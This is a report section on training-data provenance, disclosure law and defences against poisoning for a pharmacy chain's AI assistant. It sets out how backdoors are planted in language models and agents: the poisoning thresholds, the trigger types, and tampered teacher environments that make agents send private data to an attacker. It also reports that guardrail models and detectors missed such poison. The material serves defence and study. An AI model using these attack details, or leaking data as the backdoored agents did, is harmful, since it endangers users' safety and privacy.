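The table is a short lineage record for the third version of the pharmacy's assistant. A full record would also include the complete hashes, the names of the staff involved and the location of each file.

| Item | What the chain recorded | What the chain cannot fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Developer, version, licence and download date; hashes of all files; signature matched the identity on the developer's website | Pretraining sources; what the developer filtered out; who wrote the post-training examples |
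| 28,000 pairs from old chats | Exported 12 January 2026; cleaning script 1.4; 2,310 pairs removed, with a list; hashes before and after | Whether each customer wrote in good faith; what staff deleted before the export |
| 9,000 pairs from the contractor | Delivered 20 January 2026 under a written contract; hash on arrival; a pharmacist reviewed a sample of 500 | Who wrote the pairs, because the contractor bought them from a firm that has closed; whether a language model wrote any |
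| 3,000 pairs from pharmacists | Author, reviewer and source leaflet for every pair; hash for every pair | None |
| Fine-tuning | Run on 2 March 2026; hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the finished model; code version, settings and order of examples | None |
| Document store at release | Hash, uploader and date for each of 20,000 pages; log of later edits | Where outside sellers got the claims on 5,000 product pages |
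| Release | In service from 16 March 2026; test results; approved by the head pharmacist | None |

The chain should write "unknown" in any field it can't fill and note whom it asked and when, because an empty field could also mean that nobody tried. The chain can also use the record to set priorities. The contractor's pairs have the weakest history of the three fine-tuning sets, so the chain should either read all 9,000, which would take one person about 150 hours, or train without them.

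Unlike the other gaps, those in the first row will remain however much work is done along the chain, because only the developer knows what the model was trained on. How much the developer has to tell a buyer depends on the law and the contract.

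## What suppliers must disclose and what a buyer can ask

The European Union and California both require developers of large language models to publish information about their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as an example of who should benefit from the EU's version. The sponsor of California's law wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Lawmakers did not write these rules mainly to address poisoning, so a buyer worried about it has to ask the supplier for most of the answers and get them into the contract.

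### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on data quality and poisoning cover only high-risk systems. These are systems used in fields the Act lists, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 10 deals with data governance. The provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must train and test the system on data that meets set criteria. It must know where the data came from and how people collected, labelled and cleaned it. It must also look for biases and gaps and make the data as free of errors as it can. A provider could do all this and still miss a backdoor, because poisoned examples can look like good data.

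The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to deliberate attacks on training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". A provider that builds on a downloaded model therefore has to consider whether that model, as well as its own training data, has been poisoned. It is less clear how the Act applies to documents that a system reads while answering, because the Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and a seller who puts a false claim on its own product page has permission to edit that page.

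Neither article applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. One reason was a lack of technical standards for providers to follow. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The pharmacy's assistant is probably not high-risk while it gives general information. If it recommended doses to individual patients, regulators might treat it as a medical device, and the duties would apply from August 2028.

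Article 53 is already in force and covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. The developer must give technical documentation to companies that build products on its model. Under Annex XII of the Act, this includes the type, provenance and curation of the training data, though the developer may protect its trade secrets. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content on the Commission's form. Developers of free open-source models must publish the summary but are generally exempt from providing the private documentation, as a chart in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) shows.

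The private documentation is likely to be more useful to a deployer. The pharmacy chain could ask for it because the chain builds its own assistant. If the chain bought a finished one, the seller would receive the documentation, and the chain would have to ask the seller for it.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A missing summary is not always a breach, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were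 on the EU market before August 2025, according to the blogger Maynard.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to Californians, including free ones, and it covers releases going back to 2022. A developer must address 12 topics on its website, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning and any use of synthetic (model-generated) data. The law asks for a "high-level summary" without defining how much detail is enough, as the news site PYMNTS points out. It sets no penalty of its own, though the state could probably sue under its general unfair competition law.

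Anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and fine-tuning can be a substantial modification. If the pharmacy offered its assistant to Californians, it might have to publish a summary of its own 40,000 pairs.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, so developers still had to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and no court has given a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

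### What suppliers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed seven-page EU form. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and does not give the version. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as academic repositories and document-hosting services. It describes filters for quality, duplicates, illegal content and personal information, but mentions no check for tampering.

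OpenAI may train on conversations from products such as ChatGPT unless users opt out, so ordinary users can add text to the training data. OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If somebody found a backdoor in GPT-5.5, a buyer would know to ask about GPT-6 Astra too.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few short paragraphs and lists only categories of data, such as publicly available data and data from partners. OpenAI writes there that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates the start of crawling to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date probably refers to pages in someone else's archive, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in either document. Inflection AI's *Training Data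 Transparency Statement* (2025), also written for California, describes the company's sources as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets.

Suppose the pharmacy chain learns that someone bought a lapsed medical website and filled it with false doses from March to June 2025. The California documents would not help the chain find out whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on those pages. The chain could work out from OpenAI's EU summary that the pages might be in the training data, but the same is true of almost any public page from those months. If OpenAI had named the Common Crawl versions it used, the chain could have searched them for the site, but it still wouldn't know whether OpenAI's filters had removed the pages.

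Other large developers are no more specific. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had listed the websites it crawled and that most of those using Common Crawl had not said which version. The lab has since found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives all six graded summaries from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic a D+ for usefulness. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one.

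Seven summaries got an A+ for usefulness, including those from Pleias, a French company, and the Swiss AI Initiative. Both release their training data or the means to rebuild it. A deployer could search such data for the lapsed medical website and find the actual pages, but the search could miss pages that the developer did not release. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that outsiders can test whether a model trained on the data its developer released, but can hardly prove that the developer left nothing out.

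### Questions to put to a supplier

The questions below are in order of how much a full answer would help a buyer.

| Question | A good answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What did you train on, and when did you collect it? | Named datasets with versions and dates, the models that generated synthetic data, and an offer to look up particular pages | A bill of materials with hashes; the results of lookups for pages the buyer chooses |
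| Who can add to the data or change it? | Every group with write access, including users and subcontractors, and who reviews what each group writes | The access policy; an extract from the change log for one dataset |
| How did you screen the data? | The checks at each stage, how much they removed and what they are known to miss | Results of a test in which staff planted bad items and counted how many the checks caught |
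| How did you test for hidden behaviour? | The kinds of trigger, the number of prompts and attempts, and all results for the exact version on sale | The test report; proof that the same tests found a backdoor planted on purpose in another model |
| When will you tell us about an incident? | A fixed number of days after the supplier first suspects tampering, with a list of affected versions | A contract clause; an example of an earlier notice |
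| Can we go back to an earlier version? | Version names that never change meaning, and a stated period for which old versions stay available | A contract clause; a rehearsal in which the buyer switches back |

The buyer should put the most effort into the supplier's offer to look up pages. In this arrangement, which Shen and colleagues call membership access, the buyer submits a document and learns only whether it is in the training data. A lookup reveals little about the rest of the dataset, and it would answer the pharmacy's question about the medical website. The buyer should include an invented page among its requests, because a supplier that reports finding it is not really searching. Lookups work less well for short or common passages, which may appear in many places with small differences.

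A supplier that answers a question about screening with "We filter our data for quality and safety" hasn't told the buyer how many false claims get through. If the supplier instead reported that it had planted 200 false doses and its checks had caught 170, the buyer would know that about 15% of similar errors get through. The buyer should also ask what the 30 missed items had in common.

The clause on incidents should cover suspected tampering and problems at the supplier's own suppliers. If it covers only confirmed attacks, the supplier can stay silent for the months it may take to find out whether a change was deliberate.

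A buyer is most likely to get firm promises on the last two questions. A large AI company will probably refuse to list its sources for one pharmacy chain, but it can promise notice and fixed versions without revealing anything about its data. These terms also limit the damage when nobody knows the cause of a problem. If the assistant starts giving strange answers, the chain can return to last month's version while somebody investigates.

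Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the provider of such a system and its model supplier will have to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts free open-source tools and components from this duty, but not free open-source general-purpose models. It isn't obvious how a company that downloads a model from a public website would get such an agreement.

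### The case for secrecy

xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later filing it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California answers that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Critics of the lawsuit object that xAI is claiming other people's work as its own secret, a point that CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) includes in its background to the case. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a selection can be valuable even when every item in it is public.

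xAI also argues that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds its models. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief from a free-speech organisation that takes a different view, arguing that the public needs more information about these systems.

Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish a list of data sources, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the list from a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, since companies routinely share secrets with customers this way.

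Suppliers can also argue that disclosure helps attackers, which is the more serious objection for this report. Anyone who wanted to poison LAION-400M through expired domains could check its list of addresses for domains that had lapsed. A list of the sites a developer crawls would help them just as much. Open lookups would let attackers check whether their own pages were in a model's training data. This would remove much of the uncertainty that makes pretraining an unattractive target.

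However, attackers can already find out some of this. Common Crawl and Wikipedia are obvious sources to target. OpenAI publishes its crawler's name and IP addresses, so site owners can see its visits in their server logs. A list that a developer publishes after training comes too late to help attackers poison that model, but it does help them guess where the developer will crawl next.

Suppliers should publish dataset names, versions and dates, which are of little use to an attacker. They should give full lists of sites and lookups only to customers and auditors who sign an agreement, and should limit the number of requests. They can reasonably keep the exact filter settings secret, because an attacker could use them to write text that gets past the filters, but they can still share how many planted items the filters caught.

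### The pharmacy's choice

The chain is planning the next version of its assistant. It can download a model again or use a hosted one, which runs on the supplier's computers and which it would access over the internet. The table splits downloaded models into two columns because their developers differ so much in what they disclose.

| Question | Hosted commercial model | Downloaded model, data kept private | Downloaded model, data released |
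|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and dates | Public summary and private documentation | Public summary, if the developer has published one | The chain can search the data |
| Write access | Whatever the supplier agrees to answer | Whatever the developer has published | The chain can see the sources and judge who writes to them |
| Screening | Whatever the supplier agrees to answer | Whatever the developer has published | The chain can check samples of what passed |
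| Hidden behaviour | Supplier's report; the chain can only test by asking questions | The chain can also examine the weights | The chain can examine the weights and look for a trigger in the data |
| Notice of incidents | A duty, if the contract includes one | Usually none; the chain must follow the developer's announcements | Usually none; the chain must follow the developer's announcements |
| Earlier versions | Until the supplier retires them | For as long as the chain keeps the file | For as long as the chain keeps the file |

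A downloaded model with released training data is the best choice if it does well enough on the pharmacists' test questions. The assistant mostly answers from leaflets and the chain's own policies, so it may not need the strongest model. The main weakness of a downloaded model is that nobody has promised to warn the chain about problems, so someone on the staff would have to check the developer's announcements every week.

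If no such model is accurate enough, the decision is closer. A hosted supplier hears about problems from many customers and can replace a faulty model for all of them at once. But it can also retire the version the chain has tested, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 Mini, and the chain would then have to fine-tune and test a new one. The chain should choose the hosted model only if the supplier agrees in writing to report suspected tampering and to keep each version available long enough to test its replacement, perhaps six months. Without those terms, it should download a model, keep the file and check that the public summary exists. AI Accountability Lab could find no summary for some models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS from OpenAI and Granite 4.1 from IBM.

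The chain can ask the same questions of the contractor that sold it 9,000 question-and-answer pairs. It has far more bargaining power with this contractor, because a small firm that wants another order has a reason to answer. The chain can refuse to pay for any future batch that arrives without writers' codes and sources. Nobody can now identify who wrote the pairs it already has, so it will have to examine that data directly.

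## Checking training data before using it

The pharmacy chain has to check all 40,000 question-and-answer pairs before it fine-tunes the next version of its assistant, starting with the 9,000 whose writers are unknown. Most of the faults it finds will be ordinary mistakes, but the checks will also catch some deliberately poisoned pairs. The chain runs automatic checks first so that pharmacists don't spend time on pairs that software can reject.

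| Step | What the chain does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict sources | Accepts only batches with a named supplier, a date and a hash, and leaves out any it doesn't need | Bad pairs from a trusted supplier |
| Remove duplicates | Deletes exact copies and reads near-copies before deleting them | The same false claim in different words |
| Validate format and labels | Rejects empty answers, invisible text, unknown medicine names and doses outside the leaflet's range | A false answer in the correct form |
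| Review a random sample | Has pharmacists compare each sampled pair with the current leaflet | Rare faults, and faults that reviewers don't recognise |
| Screen for outliers | Has software rank the pairs by how unusual they are, and reads the top of the list | Poison that looks like ordinary data |
| Hold back suspect items | Moves them to a separate file with the reason | Anything nobody suspected |
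| Approve a fixed version | Records the file's hash and trains only on that file | Whatever the earlier steps missed |

Fifty copies of a false answer affect training far more than one copy does. Duplicates would also distort the random sample, so the chain should remove them before drawing it. A person needs to read near-copies, because warnings about two different medicines may differ by only one word.

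### Ordinary defects

Even carefully prepared data contains many errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. They used software to pick out labels that were probably wrong, and people then checked them. Removing or correcting the errors did not change how models ranked.

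Tests for language models also contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular knowledge test, had an error, and they found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked.

If 3.3% of the chain's pairs were wrong, it would have 1,320 bad pairs even without an attacker. Labeling a picture differs from answering a question about a medicine, so the chain should measure its own error rate. Errors also matter more in the chain's data, because a single wrong dose can hurt a customer, while a few wrong picture labels may not change which model wins a comparison.

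Some of the staff answers in the 28,000 old chats are out of date, for example because a shop has changed its hours or a manufacturer has lowered a maximum dose. If the data also contains the newer answer, the model trains on two answers that conflict. The chain can sort the question-and-answer pairs by medicine, have software list those with conflicting numbers, and ask a pharmacist to settle each conflict. It should drop answers about opening hours, because the assistant can look up the hours in the document store.

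Developers who train models on text written by earlier models also risk model collapse, in which models get worse as this training continues. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment with a series of language models, each trained on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense.

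Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse happens because each generation's text replaces the original data. When they added the generated text to the human text instead, quality did not decline. They also analysed a simple linear model, and found that its error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first value if the data accumulates.

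The dispute over model collapse continues partly because people mean different things by the term. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions in the research. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model can stop improving as its dataset grows if even 1% of the data is generated, which is a much milder failure than producing nonsense. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its earlier models, so generated text doesn't ruin a model by itself.

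Collapse is a small risk for the pharmacy as long as it keeps the pairs its pharmacists wrote and doesn't train each version mainly on the previous version's chats. The more immediate danger is that a chatbot wrote some of the contractor's answers and got the facts wrong.

### How many pairs to review

Let *p* be the share of bad pairs. A pair drawn at random is good with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* such pairs are all good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad pair, the chain needs this probability to be 5% or less, which gives

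*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With 250 poisoned pairs among 40,000, *p* is 0.625% and *n* is 478. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad pairs they see, the effective *p* halves and *n* rises to 958. The table also covers 90 and 50 poisoned pairs, because Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 to plant a backdoor reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

| Poisoned pairs in 40,000 | Pairs to review if reviewers recognise all | Pairs to review if they recognise half |
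|---|---|---|
| 250 | 478 (8 hours) | 958 (16 hours) |
| 90 | 1,330 (22 hours) | 2,662 (44 hours) |
| 50 | 2,396 (40 hours) | 4,792 (80 hours) |

The hours are based on one minute per pair. Even the largest figure is two working weeks for one person, so random review is practical for a dataset of this size.

Reviewers may recognise fewer than half of the poisoned examples if the poison is well made. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack. They missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and only slight changes to the picture. If pharmacists recognised 14% of 250 poisoned pairs, they would have to review about 3,420 pairs. A false dose is easier to spot than a few altered pixels if the reviewer checks it against the leaflet, but a backdoor made of individually harmless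 answers could be as hard to spot as the pixels.

Reviewers will find far more ordinary errors than poisoned pairs. At a 3.3% error rate, a sample of 478 would contain about 16 ordinary errors and three poisoned pairs. For each bad pair, reviewers should record the source, the writer if known, and what is wrong, so that they can spot patterns. Three wrong answers that all favour the same brand, for example, deserve more attention than a larger number of unrelated errors.

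The chain should sample each source separately. If all 250 poisoned pairs came from the contractor, they would make up 2.8% of its 9,000 pairs, and a sample of 107 would probably include one. The pharmacist who reviewed 500 of the contractor's pairs for the current version would very likely have found an attack that large. But if all 500 were good, the chain could be 95% confident only that the batch contained fewer than about 53 bad pairs. Fifty can be enough for a backdoor, so the review could not rule one out.

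Pretraining data is much harder to check by sampling. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. If the share of documents were the same, reviewers would have to read about 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. At a minute per document, one person working 40 hours a week would need 15 years.

A large AI company could afford that much reading, but its reviewers would probably find only one of the 250 poisoned documents. They would also have to recognise it, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a fluent false claim on a subject they don't know. If they recognised one poisoned document in ten, they would need to read about 19 million documents to find one. Pretraining developers therefore have to rely on restricting sources and on filtering software, and use human readers mainly to check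 what the software lets through.

### Screening for outliers

Software can examine every item, so it might find poison that checking a sample would miss. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a well-known method that uses a spectral signature, a trace that poisoned examples leave in a model trained on them. A model turns each item it processes into a long list of numbers called a representation. The trigger in a poisoned item is a strong clue to the answer the attacker wants, so training makes it prominent in the representation. The representations of poisoned items then lie close together and away from the rest.

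The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects the representation *R*(*xᵢ*) of every item *xᵢ* that has a given label. Software subtracts the average representation *R̄* and finds *v*, the direction in which the items vary most. Each item's outlier score is

*sᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

which is large for items that lie far from the average in that direction. The defender removes the items with the highest scores, taking out one and a half times as many as the attacker could have added, and trains a new model on the rest.

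Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a public set of small images in ten categories. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger, to the 5,000 training images in one category. In nine of the 16 main tests, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst test, it missed 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate on 1,000 triggered images fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. A model trained on clean data made the same error 1.2% of the time.

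The method requires a second training run and discards some good data. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375, at least 125 of them clean. The defender also has to guess how many items an attacker could have added.

Rare poison is harder to separate. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the average clean item and the average poisoned item is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *σ*² is a limit on how much each group varies in any direction. At 5% poison the threshold is 120*σ*². At the pharmacy's 0.625% it is 960*σ*², so the two averages would have to be about 2.8 times as far apart as at 5%. The method can still succeed below the threshold, but this isn't guaranteed. The chain could improve its chances by running the method on one subject at a time. For example, 250 poisoned pairs would make up 12.5% of a set of 2,000 pairs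 about painkillers.

The method also needs some adjustment for data other than images. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough to separate poisoned code from clean code, and used ten.

Checks performed poorly in later tests on language-model data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. It tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that rated the quality of each example. Most of the set-ups found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

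*Phantom Transfer*, the attack whose effect depends on the percentage of poison, survived all 11 data checks its developers tried, including spectral signatures. The developers first confirmed that their main checks worked on a standard backdoor, where a word-frequency check and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned example. None of the main checks caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer*. The poisoned answers, written by a language model, looked harmless when read one by one, and telling the judge exactly how the attack worked did not help much.

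This result is serious for anyone who buys machine-written training data, but the test was severe for outlier screening because most of the datasets were entirely poisoned and had no clean majority for the poison to differ from. The developers also did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. The result is a reason to record which model wrote each batch and to avoid letting one outside batch make up most of a dataset.

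### Measuring an example's influence

Another approach looks at what each example does to the model. Influence functions, which *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses to find examples that make a model produce toxic text, predict how different an answer would be with or without a particular example. They do this without training the model again. In the standard formula, the effect on an output *f* of giving example *xᵢ* slightly more weight is

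influence ≈ −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*xᵢ*)

∇*L*(*xᵢ*) describes how the model's error on the example changes with its parameters, and ∇*f* describes how its output changes with them. *H* measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves, and so how strongly the other examples limit a change to the parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, *H* would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so software can only approximate it.

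*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used influence to find poison in the training data of models that summarise text. The 10% of examples with the greatest influence included 71% to 73% of the poisoned ones, and the top 20% included 87% to 89%. If the pharmacy got the same results with 250 poisoned pairs, its staff would find about 180 by reading the top 4,000. The remaining 70 could still be enough for a backdoor. Reading the top 8,000 would leave about 30, but would take 133 hours. The poison in those experiments taught obvious contradictions, such as a negative summary of a positive document, so subtler poison might rank lower.

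Influence analysis is most useful when someone has already found a bad answer and wants to know which training examples caused it. It is less useful against an undiscovered backdoor, because the defender doesn't know which output to examine. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, since a backdoored model answers ordinary test questions correctly.

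### Searching from a few confirmed examples

Once a reviewer has confirmed even two poisoned items, the search becomes easier. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for this situation. In its standard test on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten categories and two confirmed poisons. Software compares every other training image with these 22 and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

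*ĝᵢ* = Σⱼ e^(*τ* · sim(*i*, *j*)) *gⱼ* / Σⱼ e^(*τ* · sim(*i*, *j*))

Here sim(*i*, *j*) measures how alike images *i* and *j* are, and *gⱼ* is 1 if verified image *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. *τ* sets how much the closest matches count. The result is a weighted average of the verified images' labels, and SAGE removes image *i* if that average is at least 0.5. The software learns how to judge similarity by training on a separate set of images, because 22 examples are far too few.

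In a test of SAGE, a method for removing poisoned training data, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average while removing less than 2% of the data, although 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. EPIC, a rival method, did as well in one setting but removed about 20,000 images, compared with SAGE's 900. SAGE took four minutes to check the whole dataset, after half an hour of one-time preparation.

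SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It cut their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, depending on the attack. On a harder set of images, it found only 126 of 250 poisons, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The choice of clean examples matters too. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of evenly across categories, SAGE removed at least 1,500 clean images. They did not test the effect of wrongly marking a poisoned image as clean, but they cite evidence that this mistake is dangerous for other defences, including one that did worse than chance after a single poisoned image got into its 100 supposedly clean ones.

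SAGE has been tested only on images, and nobody has tried it against an attacker who deliberately makes each poisoned item different. The pharmacy can still use the idea. If the random sample turns up three pairs that promote the same brand, staff should search the whole dataset for pairs with similar wording, subjects or recommendations. They should read the results before deciding which pairs to delete.

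### Data for agents

If the chain later lets its assistant place orders or update customer accounts, it will have to train on examples of actions as well as answers. Actions are harder to screen because sending a customer's details to another company may be correct in one task and theft in the next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways for an attacker to plant a backdoor in such an agent:

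- A data supplier includes poisoned examples in the fine-tuning set.
- A model supplier provides a base model that already contains a backdoor.
- Someone tampers with a web page or tool that a stronger "teacher" agent uses while it records examples. Hidden instructions make the teacher misbehave, and the developer then trains a cheaper agent on the recording.

In every case the backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server. The researchers tested agents three times on 115 customer-service tasks in an online shop and twice on 165 web-browsing tasks, and measured the share of tasks in which the agent leaked data.

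The effect of poisoned examples from a supplier rose sharply past a threshold. In a customer-service dataset of about 4,000 examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused them in 97%. In the web dataset of about 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones.

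The kind of trigger made a large difference. When 5% of the web examples were poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger of 100 tokens worked in 98% of tasks, while a random-looking one worked in 8%. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between file paths and rare strings in their pretraining experiments.

Backdoors in base models survived further training on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the customer-service agent still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks, and the web agent did so in all of them. The dose was extreme, with 50% of the customer-service examples and 25% of the web examples poisoned. Clean training may work better with more data, since Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples almost removed a backdoor, but a deployer with a few thousand examples shouldn't rely on it.

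Tampering with the teacher's environment was just as effective, although the attacker never touched the dataset. It produced 200 poisoned examples for customer service and 1,242 for the web, and the trained agents leaked data in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of web tasks. The trigger was the hidden instruction itself, as in ordinary prompt injection, but the poisoned training had made the agents much easier to hijack. Without that training, the same instruction worked on only 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks.

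Boisvert and colleagues then tried to screen the data with four guardrail models, which flag unsafe text. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, followed by the share of clean examples flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail model | Poisoned supplier, web | Poisoned supplier, customer service | Tampered surroundings, web | Tampered surroundings, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1%; 0.1% | 0.0%; 0.9% | 0.0%; 0.0% | 0.0%; 0.9% |
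| AprielGuard | 3.2%; 0.6% | 4.3%; 6.3% | 69.3%; 0.0% | 9.7%; 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0%; 0.8% | 0.0%; 0.2% | 0.0%; 0.0% | 0.0%; 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5%; 9.3% | 7.8%; 51.8% | 6.6%; 6.0% | 20.8%; 50.3% |

AprielGuard's 69.3% is the only good result, but it would still leave about 380 poisoned web examples, more than the 225 that had some effect in the first experiment. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card details. The pharmacy's data is also full of personal details, so it could trigger the same false alarms.

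When GPT-5 mini judged the agent's actions as the agent worked, it caught every malicious action in web tasks with no false alarms. In customer service tasks, it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions.

The researchers also tested a detector called Watch the Weights on the backdoored base models. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags any task that activates them in an unusual way. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so it was almost no help in telling triggered tasks from harmless ones. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the data they used to teach it what normal activity looks like, which differed from the agents' real tasks. Deployers would often have the same difficulty finding data that matches their agents'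 tasks.

The safest response for the pharmacy is to control how it collects the examples. It should record agents only on copies of its own systems, with pages and tools that outsiders can't edit. Software can also check every recorded action against a list of approved destinations, which would catch a transfer to an unknown server without relying on whether the surrounding text looked suspicious.

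### Splitting the data among models that vote

A defender who can't find every poisoned item can limit the effect that a few of them have. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A hash of each item determines its part, so adding an item doesn't move any of the others.

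With 50 models, suppose 35 vote for one answer and 15 for another. An inserted item goes into one part and can change at most one vote. In the worst case, it takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Nine inserted items could reduce the result to 26 against 24, but they couldn't overturn it. A tenth could produce a tie. In general, *k* insertions cannot change the result if

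votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2*k* + 1

This guarantee is proven, so it holds however the poison is designed. Altering an existing item amounts to deleting one item and inserting another, which can affect two models, so the same vote is safe against only four altered items.

The protection lowers accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 50 models was right about 70% of the time, while the ordinary model that Tran and colleagues trained on the same images reached 93%. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and adding or removing up to nine training images in total could not change it. Using 250 models lowered accuracy to 56% and the guarantee to five training images, because the weaker models agreed less often.

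A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the next, so a guarantee for a single vote is not enough. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the method by having the models vote on every token or on whole phrases. They also calculate how many items an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful output, which is often more useful than a guarantee that no word will change.

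In one experiment, 50,000 examples of agents choosing tools were split evenly among 500 small language models, which then voted on which tool to use. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But the models had to run in turn on one graphics processor, which increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

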